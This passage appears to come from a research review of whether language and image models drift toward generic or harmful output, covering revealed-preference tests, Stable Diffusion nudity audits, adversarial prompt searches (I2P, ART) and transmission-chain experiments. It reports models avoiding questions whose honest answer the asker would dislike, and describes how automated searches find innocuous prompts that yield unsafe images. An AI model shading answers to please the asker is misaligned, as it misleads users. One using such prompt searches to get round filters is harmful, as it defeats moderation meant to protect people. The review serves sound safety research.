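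An appendix to *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that degenerate text made up 2.1% of the output of the base model Gemma-2-2B and 8.1% of that of Llama-3.1-8B, also a base model. These figures are not comparable with the 6.8%, because the prompts asked for a story or an explanation on a named topic, and the outputs stopped after at most 128 tokens. Liu and colleagues also used contrastive search, a decoding method that reduces repetition by considering the few likeliest tokens and penalising those that resemble the text so far. And they counted an output as degenerate if it had no more than two words, or if at least 60% of its four-word sequences were repeats.

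The comparison is fair within the study because both models received the same prompts and settings. The larger model did about four times worse. It is not yet known whether post-training makes loops rarer or more frequent. Testing this would require running the base and post-trained versions of the same model under identical conditions, preferably for thousands of tokens.

### Free choice inside the chat template

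Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from 10 providers as assistants, which is how people normally use them. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers asked each model 20 times to write about anything it wanted, in any format and style.

Of the 400 pieces, 336 (84%) were labeled "contemplative". The next most common tones were "whimsical" (19 pieces) and "lyrical" (17). Memory was the most common theme (38 pieces), followed by attention (28). Other themes included silence, stillness and imperfection. Informative or instructive writing was rare, although it is most of what people ask these models to produce.

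The 84% figure makes the agreement look more complete than it is. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 20 models that wrote the pieces, also labeled them. It could make up its own labels, and "contemplative" fits many kinds of essay. The themes also varied more than the tone, since memory and attention together account for only about a sixth of the pieces. Wang and colleagues collected no human essays for comparison. People asked to write about anything might well turn reflective too, though probably fewer than 84% of them would.

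In a second set of 400 sessions, the same models had a computer terminal, web access and some "free time", for up to 10 turns. The sameness largely disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often had trouble using the tools and quit early. More capable models tended to make more tool calls per session (the correlation with a general capability index was 0.65).

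Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested in both settings, so the contemplative tone can't simply be what a model produces whenever it is given no topic. It has at least as much to do with the request to write something. The comparison with Kwon and Zou supports this. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 appear in both studies, and the GPT-OSS family wrote mostly code and mathematics without a chat template, after openings that never asked for a piece of writing. A model's default output varies a good deal with how it is prompted, even when the prompt specifies no topic.

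None of this measures harm, but another of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer. They showed each model two questions, let it choose one, and had it answer the one it chose. From the choices they calculated Elo scores, the system that chess uses for ranking players, in which a difference of d points corresponds to a winning chance of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Explicit obscenity lowered a question's score by 463 points, so the models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar clean one about 6.5% of the time. A high risk that the answer would do harm lowered the score by 120 points, giving the question a 33% chance of being chosen. Less desirably, the models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, which lowered the score by 310 points and the chance of being chosen to 14%.

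If these models were drawn to lurid material, the first number would probably go the other way. But Wang and colleagues had removed harmful questions from the real ones they used, so the test covers mild cases, and the models themselves judged which questions were obscene or risky. The researchers also tested no base models. They call some of the preferences "emergent", such as the one for questions that invite abstract reflection, because no training objective targets them. Without base models this is a guess, since human raters may have liked reflective prose and rewarded it during post-training without anyone planning it.

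### The same metaphor from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that different models give the same answers to open-ended requests. One of its prompts asks for a metaphor about time, and according to Kwon and Zou, most answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Answers repeated both within individual models and across models from different companies. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training on human ratings, which they think rewards consensus answers and penalises variety.

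Kwon and Zou repeated this test on 14 models, with 50 answers from each, and then ran it again without the chat template. With the template, the models compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow, and the answers were much more spread out when plotted by meaning. The models, the request and the sampling settings were the same in both runs, so the template was suppressing variety that the models could still produce.

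This result comes from one prompt, and Kwon and Zou judge the spread by eye. Some of the spread may also be noise, because a model without a template may continue the request as if it were part of a worksheet instead of answering it. Still, the result is consistent with their main data. Given a single output written without a template, a simple classifier identified which of the four families had produced it 80% of the time and the exact model 50% of the time. Random guessing among the 16 models would be right about 6% of the time.

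Wang and colleagues cite *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025), which found that language models' answers resemble one another much more than humans' answers do. This supports the complaint that model output is generic, but it is not evidence of drift, because the models started fresh for each answer in these tests. Experiments with loops are needed to show whether variety shrinks further when models are fed each other's output.

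### Whether conventional writing is poor writing

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) makes the most developed version of the complaint that model output is generic. It uses the philosopher Tomas Kulka's account of kitsch. Kitsch appeals to stock emotions that nearly everyone shares, such as being moved by children at play. It is competent but conventional, so the audience recognises the subject at once, and it adds nothing to what they already associate with that subject.

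Some argue that language models almost inevitably produce kitsch, for four reasons. Next-token training rewards frequent continuations, which makes the form conventional. Broad emotions appear in the data more often than any particular subtle one, so the models express stock feelings. Training on human ratings then favors whatever most people like. Finally, a model has no inner life and therefore no artistic intention.

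The first step is wrong as stated because it conflicts with the matching argument. Suppose that at a certain point in a story, 60% of writers use a stock phrase and 40% use one of many fresher ones. A model that matches its data, sampled at temperature 1, will also use a fresh phrase 40% of the time. In a story with 20 such points, the model would use the stock phrase at all 20 about once in 27,000 samples, while a program that always picks the most likely phrase would do so every time. The same applies to stock emotions, so a base model that fits its data should be about as sentimental as the data.

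Any extra conventionality must come later, from decoding methods that drop unlikely tokens or from post-training. Klinge and colleagues mention both, and the metaphors about time are consistent with this. Their argument therefore gives some reason to think that steering pushes a model toward kitsch, but no reason to think that an unsteered model drifts into it.

The objection about artistic intention would apply to any machine-written text, whatever the text was like, so comparing texts cannot confirm or refute it.

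The remaining claims can be tested, and Klinge and colleagues ran a reader study. They took ten prize-winning stories of about 500 words from a flash-fiction competition. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, summarised the premise of each and then wrote a new story from the summary alone. In the main study, 101 paid readers, who did not know where the stories came from, chose one of four definitions of kitsch. They then said which story in each pair was kitschier and which they enjoyed more. The last two columns give estimates adjusted for differences between readers and between pairs.

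| Reader's definition of kitsch | Readers | GPT-4o story judged kitschier | Enjoyed GPT-4o story more, if they judged the human story kitschier | Enjoyed GPT-4o story more, if they judged the GPT-4o story kitschier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to take in | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

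Readers who used either of the first two definitions, which match the academic ones, mostly found GPT-4o's stories kitschier. Yet GPT-4o's stories won 67% of all preference votes, so this audience did not equate conventional writing with poor writing. The third row is the best evidence about quality. These readers took "kitsch" to mean bad writing, so they were in effect choosing the worse story, and about two times in three they chose the human one. Readers who took "kitsch" to mean easy reading tended to like GPT-4o's story more when they called it kitschier.

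The study used only ten pairs of stories and a single model, and its statistical test for enjoyment treats the 505 votes as independent, so the result is more likely to hold for other readers than for other stories. Some of the sentimentality may also have come from the summaries. One human story shows a man drinking on a park bench, and GPT-4o's summary of it mentions a parent's "heartbreaking guilt and despair". A human writer starting from that sentence might also have written something mawkish, so the fair comparison would be with human writers given the same summaries. There is other evidence that readers prefer easy texts. Klinge and colleagues cite Porter and Machery (2024), whose readers liked poems by ChatGPT 3.5 more than poems by humans, apparently because they were more straightforward.

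Klinge and colleagues reply that enjoyment is the wrong measure. A story can please and still lack what the researchers value in art, such as ambiguity or the power to disturb, and the competition's judges, who had picked the human stories, might have voted differently from paid readers online. This is a fair point about art, but it makes "low quality" a matter of one critical standard, which much popular human writing would also fail. Klinge and colleagues also predict that code and research written entirely by models will be conventional too, but the reader study is not evidence either way. A program can be checked by running it, and training that rewards passing tests does not depend on whether anyone likes the code.

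Their design also could not detect the downside of sameness across stories, because nobody read a hundred GPT-4o stories in a row. A single contemplative essay about memory may be good, but someone who read all 336 of Wang and colleagues' contemplative pieces would probably rate the last lower than the first, even if it were no worse.

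## What image generators produce from neutral or meaningless prompts

Gehman and colleagues could start a language model with only a start marker, but people almost always give an image generator a prompt. The closest substitute for no prompt is one the model cannot interpret, since it still returns a picture. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) examines such pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. It calls a picture a default image if close variants of it appear in response to many unrelated prompts.

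### Default images in Midjourney

The team wrote 130 short prompts that a user might plausibly type but that image captions seldom contain. The prompts included invented personal names, misspelled words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, abbreviations, ordinary words in Finnish and Tagalog, and "glitch tokens", which are odd strings known to make language models malfunction. The researchers looked up each prompt in a search tool covering 5.8 billion captioned images and preferred those that were missing or rare. This search only approximates what is rare in Midjourney's training data, which Midjourney does not publish. Some of the prompts also have meanings, such as "hevonen", the Finnish word for horse, and "YMCA".

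Midjourney 6.1 made four images for each prompt, with the settings for artistic flair and randomness at zero and the same seed every time. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 images by eye and identified ten default images. Many of these show human figures, usually women, often alongside or merged with birds, clouds, trees or flowers. The most recognisable, which the team named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird where her hat would be. The Tagalog word "pagpag", which refers to a dish made from scavenged leftovers, produced a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

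Much of the resemblance between these pictures probably comes from the fixed seed, the number that determines the random noise from which a picture starts. At each step, a diffusion model with guidance makes two estimates of the noise to remove, one without the prompt (n₀) and one with it (nₚ), and combines them using a guidance scale s:

noise = n₀ + s · (nₚ − n₀)

If the prompt carries no information, the two estimates agree, the bracketed term is zero, and the program continues as if there were no prompt. Two meaningless prompts that start from the same noise should therefore produce nearly the same picture, even if the model's unprompted pictures vary widely. Midjourney does not disclose its method, but the seed test fits this account. When Simonen and colleagues kept the prompt and changed the seed, they got different default images that shared only some motifs.

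The ten pictures are therefore a poor guide to how narrow the model's output is. Motifs that recur across seeds are better evidence, and the team's other tests help in assessing them. Adding "in the style of cubism" to "kinkku" (ham) changed the look but kept the motif. Placing an unknown word in a longer prompt with familiar words usually removed the default image, because the model could build a picture from the words it knew. Joining two unknown prompts still produced default images, but joining 20 mostly did not. Versions 6.0 and 6.1 gave very similar results, while 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal or abstract pictures with related motifs.

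Simonen and colleagues then analysed 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made between July 2022 and March 2025 from prompts of at most 25 characters. A program grouped images that looked alike and discarded groups whose prompts shared a word or a topic. This left 4,715 groups containing just under 5% of the images. Common subjects were portraits, a person climbing an endless staircase, and a town on a floating island. None of the ten default images appeared, which the team attributes to users' random seeds.

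The 5% figure depends on the limit on prompt length and on thresholds that the researchers chose after inspecting more than 100 ways of grouping the data, so it is not the share of Midjourney output that consists of default images. Some groups may also be reasonable responses to the prompts, since two different fantasy names could both call for a portrait of a fantasy character.

In an online survey of 48 people, a default image scored 2.4 out of 7 for satisfaction when shown beside its prompt, compared with 4.6 for an image that matched its prompt. This suggests that users dislike default images as responses, but it provides little evidence about whether the images are poor in themselves. Respondents judged one image of each kind against a prompt, and even a good portrait would score badly as a response to "horse".

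The motifs in the study are dreamlike and sometimes grotesque, but not sexual or violent. However, nobody scored the images for harm, and Midjourney moderates prompts. Its default images therefore support a limited version of the claim that models produce generic output, but don't settle whether models produce harmful output. They don't show drift either, because that would require a chain of outputs, such as one where each picture is captioned and the caption becomes the next prompt. Stable Diffusion is more useful for studying harm because its developers released the model and researchers can switch off the filter that checks finished images.

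### Nudity from prompts about bodies and women

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "<country> body" for 50 countries, such as "japanese body", generating 100 images for each. The NudeNet classifier detected exposed genitalia in about 35% of images on average and in more than 75% of those for Japan. Rates were much higher for countries in Europe, Asia and Oceania than for those in Africa or the Americas.

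Schramowski and colleagues chose the ambiguous word "body" to expose the model's biases, so the 35% cannot be the rate for images of people in general. A user could also type this prompt to get a chart of average body sizes, and for some countries the model did produce such comparisons.

Prompts that mention neither bodies nor clothing are closer to neutral. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) used Stable Diffusion prompts such as "person", "man from [place]" and "woman from [place]", and scored the images with a classifier that has a "sexy" category. The average "sexy" score was 0.06 for "person" prompts and 0.04 for "man" prompts. For "woman" prompts, it ranged from 0.11 for the UK to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. The scores for those three countries would have been higher if Stable Diffusion's filter had not withheld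 17 of the 150 images.

These scores are averages, so 0.6 does not mean that 60% of the pictures were sexual. The contrast is still large, and it is evidence against a general tendency toward sexual content, which should also have affected the "person" prompts. None of those prompts produced an image that the classifier flagged as explicit. The content changed with the words "woman" and "Colombia", which suggests that the difference comes from associations learned from captions.

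### What the training images contained

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on LAION-2B-en, 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs from the web. This dataset is part of LAION-5B, whose compilers discarded poorly matched pairs using CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption fits an image. The developers then continued training on high-resolution images and on images with high predicted aesthetic scores, but nobody filtered the data for indecent content.

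Birhane and Prabhu (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had already audited LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, and found pornography, depictions of rape, and racist slurs. LAION responded by labelling images in LAION-5B that were likely to be inappropriate, but left them in so that users could decide whether to remove them. Stable Diffusion's developers kept them in the training data for the first version.

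A later audit, *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), examined both LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), this line of work found hateful and explicit material in both. The 2024 paper also reports that Thiel identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, after which LAION took the dataset down in December 2023. Nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en are duplicates, according to earlier research that *Into the LAIONs Den* cites. Training counts a picture once for every copy, so a model that fitted this data perfectly would reproduce the most-copied pictures most often.

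The audits show that the material was in the training data, but explaining the nudity also requires a link between particular words and particular images. To look for one, Schramowski and colleagues again used CLIP, this time to retrieve the 100 images in LAION-2B-en closest to each "<country> body" phrase.

| | Average of 50 countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Nude images among the closest training images | 22% | 90% |
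| Nude images among Stable Diffusion 1.4's output | about 35% | over 75% |

The model's output has the same outlier as the data, which is good evidence that the model mirrors the data. But some rates are higher than in the data and others lower, so the model neither copied the rates nor simply exaggerated them. The 100 closest images are a rough guide to what the model learned about a phrase, and about 8% of the dataset's images had disappeared from the web before the search.

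### Rates from prompts chosen for their results

The same paper introduced I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts by real users, and its results look much worse. The prompts came from Lexica, a searchable gallery of Stable Diffusion images. Schramowski and colleagues searched it for 26 words and phrases, such as "violence", "nudity" and "theft", and collected the prompts behind up to 250 images for each. They then generated ten new images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. NudeNet or Q16, a broader classifier, flagged 39% of the new images, with rates from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content.

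These prompts led to disturbing pictures about two times in five, but that doesn't show how often innocent requests do. The prompts are in the benchmark because they had produced images close to words like "violence". Perspective API rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, but it looks for rudeness, so a polite description of a battlefield full of corpses can score low even though it asks for a disturbing picture.

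Schramowski and colleagues put Q16's false positive rate at roughly 9%. If the classifiers missed nothing, the true share t would satisfy t + 0.09 · (1 − t) = 0.39, where 0.39 is the share of images flagged, so t would be about 33%. That is still high for prompts that mostly avoid explicit words, but it applies only to this collection.

The purpose of the benchmark was to test a form of steering, also called safe latent diffusion. The program makes a third noise estimate, nᵤ, for a list of unwanted concepts such as "violence" and "nudity", and subtracts the pull toward them:

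noise = n₀ + s · (nₚ − n₀ − m · (nᵤ − n₀))

The factor m is zero where the prompt isn't leading toward the unwanted concepts, so those parts of the image stay much the same. The strongest setting reduced flagged images on I2P from 39% to 9%, about the level of the false positives. A milder setting cut nudity in the country test from about 35% to 9%, and from over 75% to 12% for Japan. Human raters judged the steered images at least as good as the originals in about 63% of comparisons. The method needs no further training, but the model must already have learned what the unwanted concepts look like, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such images from training data.

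Automated searches can also find harmless-looking prompts that yield unsafe images. Their success rates are not default rates, because the overall rate of unsafe output depends on how often people use each prompt:

overall rate = Σ P(prompt) · P(unsafe image | prompt)

A search concentrates on prompts that often produce unsafe images, regardless of how common those prompts are. If one ordinary prompt in 1,000 produces an unsafe image half the time and the others never do, the overall rate is 0.05%, but the rate among prompts found by a perfect search would be 50%.

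In *ART* (2024), 56% of the prompts written for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the paper's search method passed a safety check and then produced at least one flagged image out of five. The same was true of 16 of 255 captions of everyday photographs (6.3%). Six detectors raised 24 flags in total on the 1,240 images from captions that passed the check. Some of those flags may be on the same image, so between 16 and 24 images were flagged (1.3% to 1.9%).

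This is probably the closest available figure to a rate for ordinary use of an early Stable Diffusion model. It differs somewhat from a default rate because each caption asks for a particular scene and the researchers added standard negative prompts (lists of things to avoid) to improve image quality. Some of the flags must also be false positives, because an image counted as flagged if any one of the six detectors flagged it.

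### How the output changed between versions

Before training Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, the developers removed images that a filter had identified as sexual. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared versions 1.5 and 2.1, released in late 2022, with XL, released in July 2023. They used 1,334 prompts likely to elicit unsafe images, including 500 from the forum 4chan, and generated ten images per prompt. They also tested ten neutral prompts that each asked for a photo of a face and named only an occupation. The table also includes Schramowski and colleagues' comparison of versions 1.4 and 2.0.

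| Test | Version 1.4 or 1.5 | Version 2.0 or 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude images, "<country> body" (Schramowski and colleagues) | about 35% | 12% | not tested |
| Flagged images, sexual prompts in I2P (Schramowski and colleagues) | 35% | 29% | not tested |
| Flagged images, all of I2P (Schramowski and colleagues) | 39% | 40% | not tested |
| Flagged images, 1,334 prompts (Wu and colleagues) | 20.9% | 14.4% | 11.3% |
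| Occupations shown as only one gender, out of 10 (Wu and colleagues) | 2 | 7 | 8 |

Nudity fell by about two-thirds on the country prompts, but flagged content on I2P as a whole did not fall. A filter aimed at sexual images should have roughly this effect. Wu and colleagues inspected a small set of prompts and likewise found that violent, disturbing, hateful and political images were about equally common in all three versions.

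Filtering is not the only possible cause of the improvement. Version 2 also had a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. XL's main network is about three times larger, and Wu and colleagues can only guess that its data was filtered, because its developers have not said how they did it. The choice of prompts may also exaggerate the improvement. Wu and colleagues took 200 prompts from I2P and kept only those whose images a filter had already flagged. Those images came from early versions, and prompts chosen because one version did badly on them will tend to make the next version look better than it is.

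*ART* ranks the versions in the opposite order from Wu and colleagues, with searches succeeding for 56% of prompts on version 1.5, 58% on 2.1 and 63% on XL. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Wu and colleagues used only Stable Diffusion's own filter. On *ART*'s sexual prompts, that filter flagged 78 images from version 1.5, 46 from 2.1 and 43 from XL, out of about 1,000 each, which matches Wu and colleagues' ranking. *ART*'s other detectors cover more than sexual content, and its searches often succeeded with guns, wars and ruins.

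Version 2.1 still produced some nudity despite the filter, especially when a prompt named an artist. When asked for low-poly art (pictures built from flat geometric shapes) by the painter Bouguereau, versions 1.5 and 2.1 produced naked women that weren't in the low-poly style. Bouguereau painted many nudes, so this looks like a crude imitation of his work. XL produced clothed figures in the requested style.

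*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that people who wanted sexual images found version 2.0 unhelpful. It treats the link between filtering and reduced sexual use as strong, but adds that architecture and community preferences may have contributed. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed these confounders by training the same model on datasets that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images. Raising that share from 0% to 9.6% raised unsafe output from 16.6% to 26.4%, but only with adversarial prompts, which are designed to elicit such images. This suggests that filtering mostly changes how a model responds to people seeking unsafe images. The country test suggests an exception for harmless words that captions often pair with pornography.

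The table's last row shows a different problem. Men made up 55% of the cooks in version 1.5 and all 50 in XL. If a tenth of XL's cooks were women on average, a set of 50 would include none only about once in 200 tries. Captioned photographs of cooks surely include more than a tenth women, so XL did not match the proportions in its training data here.

Guidance may be part of the reason. In an idealised form, it changes the probability of a picture x to

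P_guided(x) ∝ P(x) · [P(x | prompt) / P(x)]ˢ

Suppose half of the faces a model makes without a prompt are men's faces, and the word "cook" should raise that share to 70%. At a common guidance scale of 7.5, the formula gives 99.8%. Real samplers follow the formula only loosely, and guidance alone would not explain why the versions differ. But the example shows how a mild association in the data can become a nearly uniform default, and why the matching argument does not apply to image generators as people normally run them. Between 2022 and 2023, Stable Diffusion's pictures became less sexual and, for these occupations, less varied.

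### Image and video models of 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have published how often the image generators of 2025 and 2026 produce unsafe output from neutral prompts. Simonen and colleagues did not measure harm, and Friedrich and colleagues trained their own models for the experiment.

The closest study is *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025). Its researchers generated images of women, men and non-binary people from positive, neutral and negative descriptions, and asked participants to rate the images. Negative descriptions led to more sexualised images for every gender, while images of women from neutral prompts received significantly lower ratings for sexual content. The 2023 results for "woman from Colombia" were different, but the prompts are not equivalent, and average ratings cannot be converted into a share of unsafe images.

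It is less clear whether anyone has run such a test on video generators. The images and videos that people post and AI-made video feeds would not show what a generator produces when nothing steers it, because people choose what to request and what to show. A proper test would run several thousand neutral prompts through a current model with its filters off and have people check every flagged result.

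## Text and images passed repeatedly between models

A transmission chain is a laboratory version of the game of telephone. One participant reworks a text and passes the result to the next, who receives nothing else. Psychologists have run such chains with people since Frederic Bartlett's experiments in the 1930s. With a language model, researchers feed each output back in as the next input. The model stays the same throughout, whereas other experiments retrain a model on its own output. It also has no access to earlier rounds, unlike a chatbot in a conversation.

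In a chain, even a slight tendency to add abuse or sensation would accumulate from step to step.

### Fifty rounds of rewriting

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each. They used six post-trained models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from Mistral AI. At every step of a chain, the model received the same instruction, which was either to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The team started from 20 human-written texts (ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social-media comments) and ran each combination of model, instruction and text five times.

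They scored every output for toxicity (using the Detoxify classifier), positivity (from −1 to 1), reading difficulty and length. Toxicity scores quickly clustered tightly around zero. The other properties changed less uniformly. On average, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama shortened the texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Positivity changed little when the models rephrased texts but clearly changed in the two freer tasks.

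One starting text is an angry message from a Vietnam veteran to someone he calls an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the veteran still ended the friendship and complained of arrogance, but the name-calling was gone. When the model instead wrote a new text inspired by the previous one, 50 times over, the result was an essay on authentic relationships, empathy and gratitude. When it wrote a continuation each time, the result after 50 rounds was a tribute to a dead friend. None of the final texts is more harmful than the original, but the essay and the tribute are far more generic.

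The starting texts had the least lasting influence in the continuation task, partly because the prompt asked for the new text only. Each step received the previous continuation without the passage it continued, so the model no longer saw the veteran's message after the first step. To check whether the freedom to change a text mattered in itself, the team kept the task fixed and asked Llama 3 8B for anything from "very minor" to "radical" changes. The more change the instruction allowed, the less the final text depended on the first one, except in length.

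### How to measure an attractor

To quantify this dependence, Perez and colleagues took the 100 chains for each model and task and fitted a straight line relating the final score to the initial score:

final = I + s · initial

Suppose someone then fed the final text into another 50-step chain, and the same line applied. The score would stop changing at the value x for which x = I + s · x, so

x = I / (1 − s)

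This is the attractor's position. Subtracting it from both sides of the fitted line gives

final − x = s · (initial − x)

A chain therefore leaves a share s of the original distance to the attractor and removes the remaining 1 − s, which the team calls the attractor's strength. Repeated chains converge whenever s is between −1 and 1.

If the score is positivity, with I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the position is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 and the strength is 0.6. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after one chain, 0.34 after two and 0.436 after three, and continues toward 0.5. If each of the 50 steps in a chain closed the same fraction of the remaining gap, that fraction would be only about 1.8%. A test of single outputs could easily miss a bias that small.

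Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. Attraction was stronger when models continued text than when they rephrased it, by 0.22 to 0.42 on the scale from 0 to 1 (a 95% credible interval). It was also stronger for toxicity than for positivity, by 0.13 to 0.36. As a check, the team estimated the attractors from only the first 10 steps. After 50 steps, the scores had moved in the predicted direction.

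However, an attractor strength of 1 means only that the final score doesn't depend on the initial one. A model that ignored its input and wrote an unrelated essay each time would have s = 0 and an attractor of strength 1 at its average score, even if the essays' scores varied widely. The spread of the final scores shows whether the texts cluster around one score. They did for toxicity, but for positivity the final texts of the two Llama models split into two groups, and a straight line can give only one attractor position for both groups.

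The toxicity result is also limited because the range of toxicity in its starting texts comes mainly from five social-media comments that the team chose to span the scale, although a rerun of Llama 3 8B with 100 starting texts gave similar results. The average can be near zero even when a few texts are highly toxic. If 1% of final texts were highly toxic, a set of 100 would contain about one, which would raise the average by roughly 0.01. The chains are good evidence that these models don't drift strongly toward abuse, but they don't rule out a low, constant rate of abusive text, such as the roughly 1% that flagged passages from base models suggest.

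### Base models in the same chains

Post-training teaches models to avoid abuse, so chains of post-trained models might only show that steering works. Perez and colleagues therefore compared the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. The toxicity level that chains were drawn toward barely differed between the two versions, but the pull was stronger after post-training. Post-training affected style more clearly, with the post-trained versions converging on shorter and more difficult texts.

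This is more direct evidence against the second claim, that unsteered models drift toward harm, than any test of single outputs. Perez and colleagues suggest that the base models already matched human preferences about toxicity because developers had curated their training data. Curation may have helped, but the matching argument is a simpler explanation. Most writing isn't abusive, so a model that imitates writing in general will sooner or later follow an abusive comment with something ordinary.

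The comparison covers only two models, and both were steered to some extent. Each prompt included an instruction to produce a certain kind of text, and the team sampled at temperature 0.8 with nucleus sampling at 0.95. A cleaner test would give a base model only the text, sample at temperature 1, and pass on the continuation.

Some chains degraded in quality. In one, Mistral 7B was continuing a text about making xiangqi (Chinese chess) accessible to disabled players when the number of hashtags jumped from 12 to 283 at step 14. By step 45, the output consisted entirely of hashtags with short slogans attached. The researchers removed such hashtags before their main analysis, so their overall figures understate this failure. Some of the overlong texts later returned to their earlier length, whereas the repetitive loops that Kwon and Zou recorded almost never ended. This is probably because each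 step in a chain begins a new output, so the model can start differently.

### Summaries that keep the bad news

An earlier study of chains seems to point the other way. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT material from five studies with human participants. In most of the experiments, they asked it to summarise and shorten a story, then repeated the request with each new summary, for three steps in all. Three steps are also standard in chains of people, according to *From Storytelling to Facebook*. Each experiment had five chains, and the researchers recorded which details of the original survived.

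In one story, a girl flying to Australia sits near a man with a nasty cold (a negative detail), and the airline moves her to business class (a positive one). The summaries kept negative details more often than positive ones. The story also has a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her, and the summaries mostly gave such ambiguous details a negative meaning. The table gives the estimated difference in the share of details retained.

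| Details retained more often | Details retained less often | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting gender stereotypes | Contradicting gender stereotypes | 6 points |
| Negative | Positive | 12 points |
| Social, such as a student's affair | Non-social, such as the weather | 32 points |
| Threats from a product | Other facts about the product | 52 points |

People who retell these stories have similar preferences. Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that the model acquired them from its training data, because writers and readers have long favoured such content. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the data, and the largest difference can be explained without such a preference. In that experiment, the facts were for a friend who wanted to buy running shoes. The most useful fact for the friend is that the shoes have a strap that can cause sprained ankles, so a good summary would keep it.

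These results differ from those of Perez and colleagues only on positivity, which was higher at the attractors for the freer tasks than at those for rephrasing. The two studies measured different things, and their results don't conflict on toxicity, because a warning about sprained ankles is negative but polite.

The instructions probably account for much of that difference. A summary mostly removes material, so any preference for some details over others changes the balance of what is left. A model that continues a text or takes inspiration from it can add material, as GPT-3.5 did when it added love, gratitude and hope to the veteran's angry message. Rephrasing is the closest of the three tasks to summarising, and it changed positivity least.

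A preference for bad news could still produce drift if it acted at every step. If each summary kept 40% of the bad details and 30% of the good ones, a story that began with equal numbers of each would have 1.3 bad details for every good one after one step and 2.4 after three. In the actual chains, most of the change came in the first step, and the story was broadly stable after that. Acerbi and Stubbersfield note that one summary is enough to produce the biases. Their result is better described as biased selection than as drift toward the negative.

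Other differences between the studies could matter. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023 and stories written to contain opposing kinds of detail. Perez and colleagues used several models, most of them newer, and ordinary texts from online collections. Running the flight story through all four instructions on one model, and scoring the outputs both ways, would show how much the instruction affects the results.

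### Captions and pictures in a loop

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL with LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. They started with 100 prompts that a search program had selected for being unlike one another, and ran each for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs. The temperature applied only to LLaVA's descriptions.

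One run started from a prime minister studying strategy documents as military action loomed. The pictures moved from a politician in front of a newspaper to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and finally to a luxurious red room. To measure such changes, the team converted each description into a vector of 384 numbers representing its meaning and calculated the cosine distance between vectors, which is zero when they point in the same direction and larger when the texts are less similar. By the end, the descriptions retained almost no trace of their starting prompts. They were about 0.85 to 0.87 away from those prompts, nearly as far as the starting prompts, which the program had picked for variety, were from one another (about 0.90).

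Changes between steps levelled off after about 20 rounds, at around 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest. Hintze and colleagues then sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, city streets at night, and pastoral villages. They call the result "visual elevator music".

The count of 12 groups is rough. The sorting method, k-means, produces as many groups as the user requests, and the team chose the number by looking for the point where adding more groups stopped improving the fit much. The same procedure found between 14 and 20 groups within single temperatures, but 700 descriptions can't contain fewer distinct motifs than 100 of them do. Still, if each temperature had led to different motifs, pooling the descriptions should have raised the count, so the drop suggests that the runs ended with similar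 motifs whatever the temperature.

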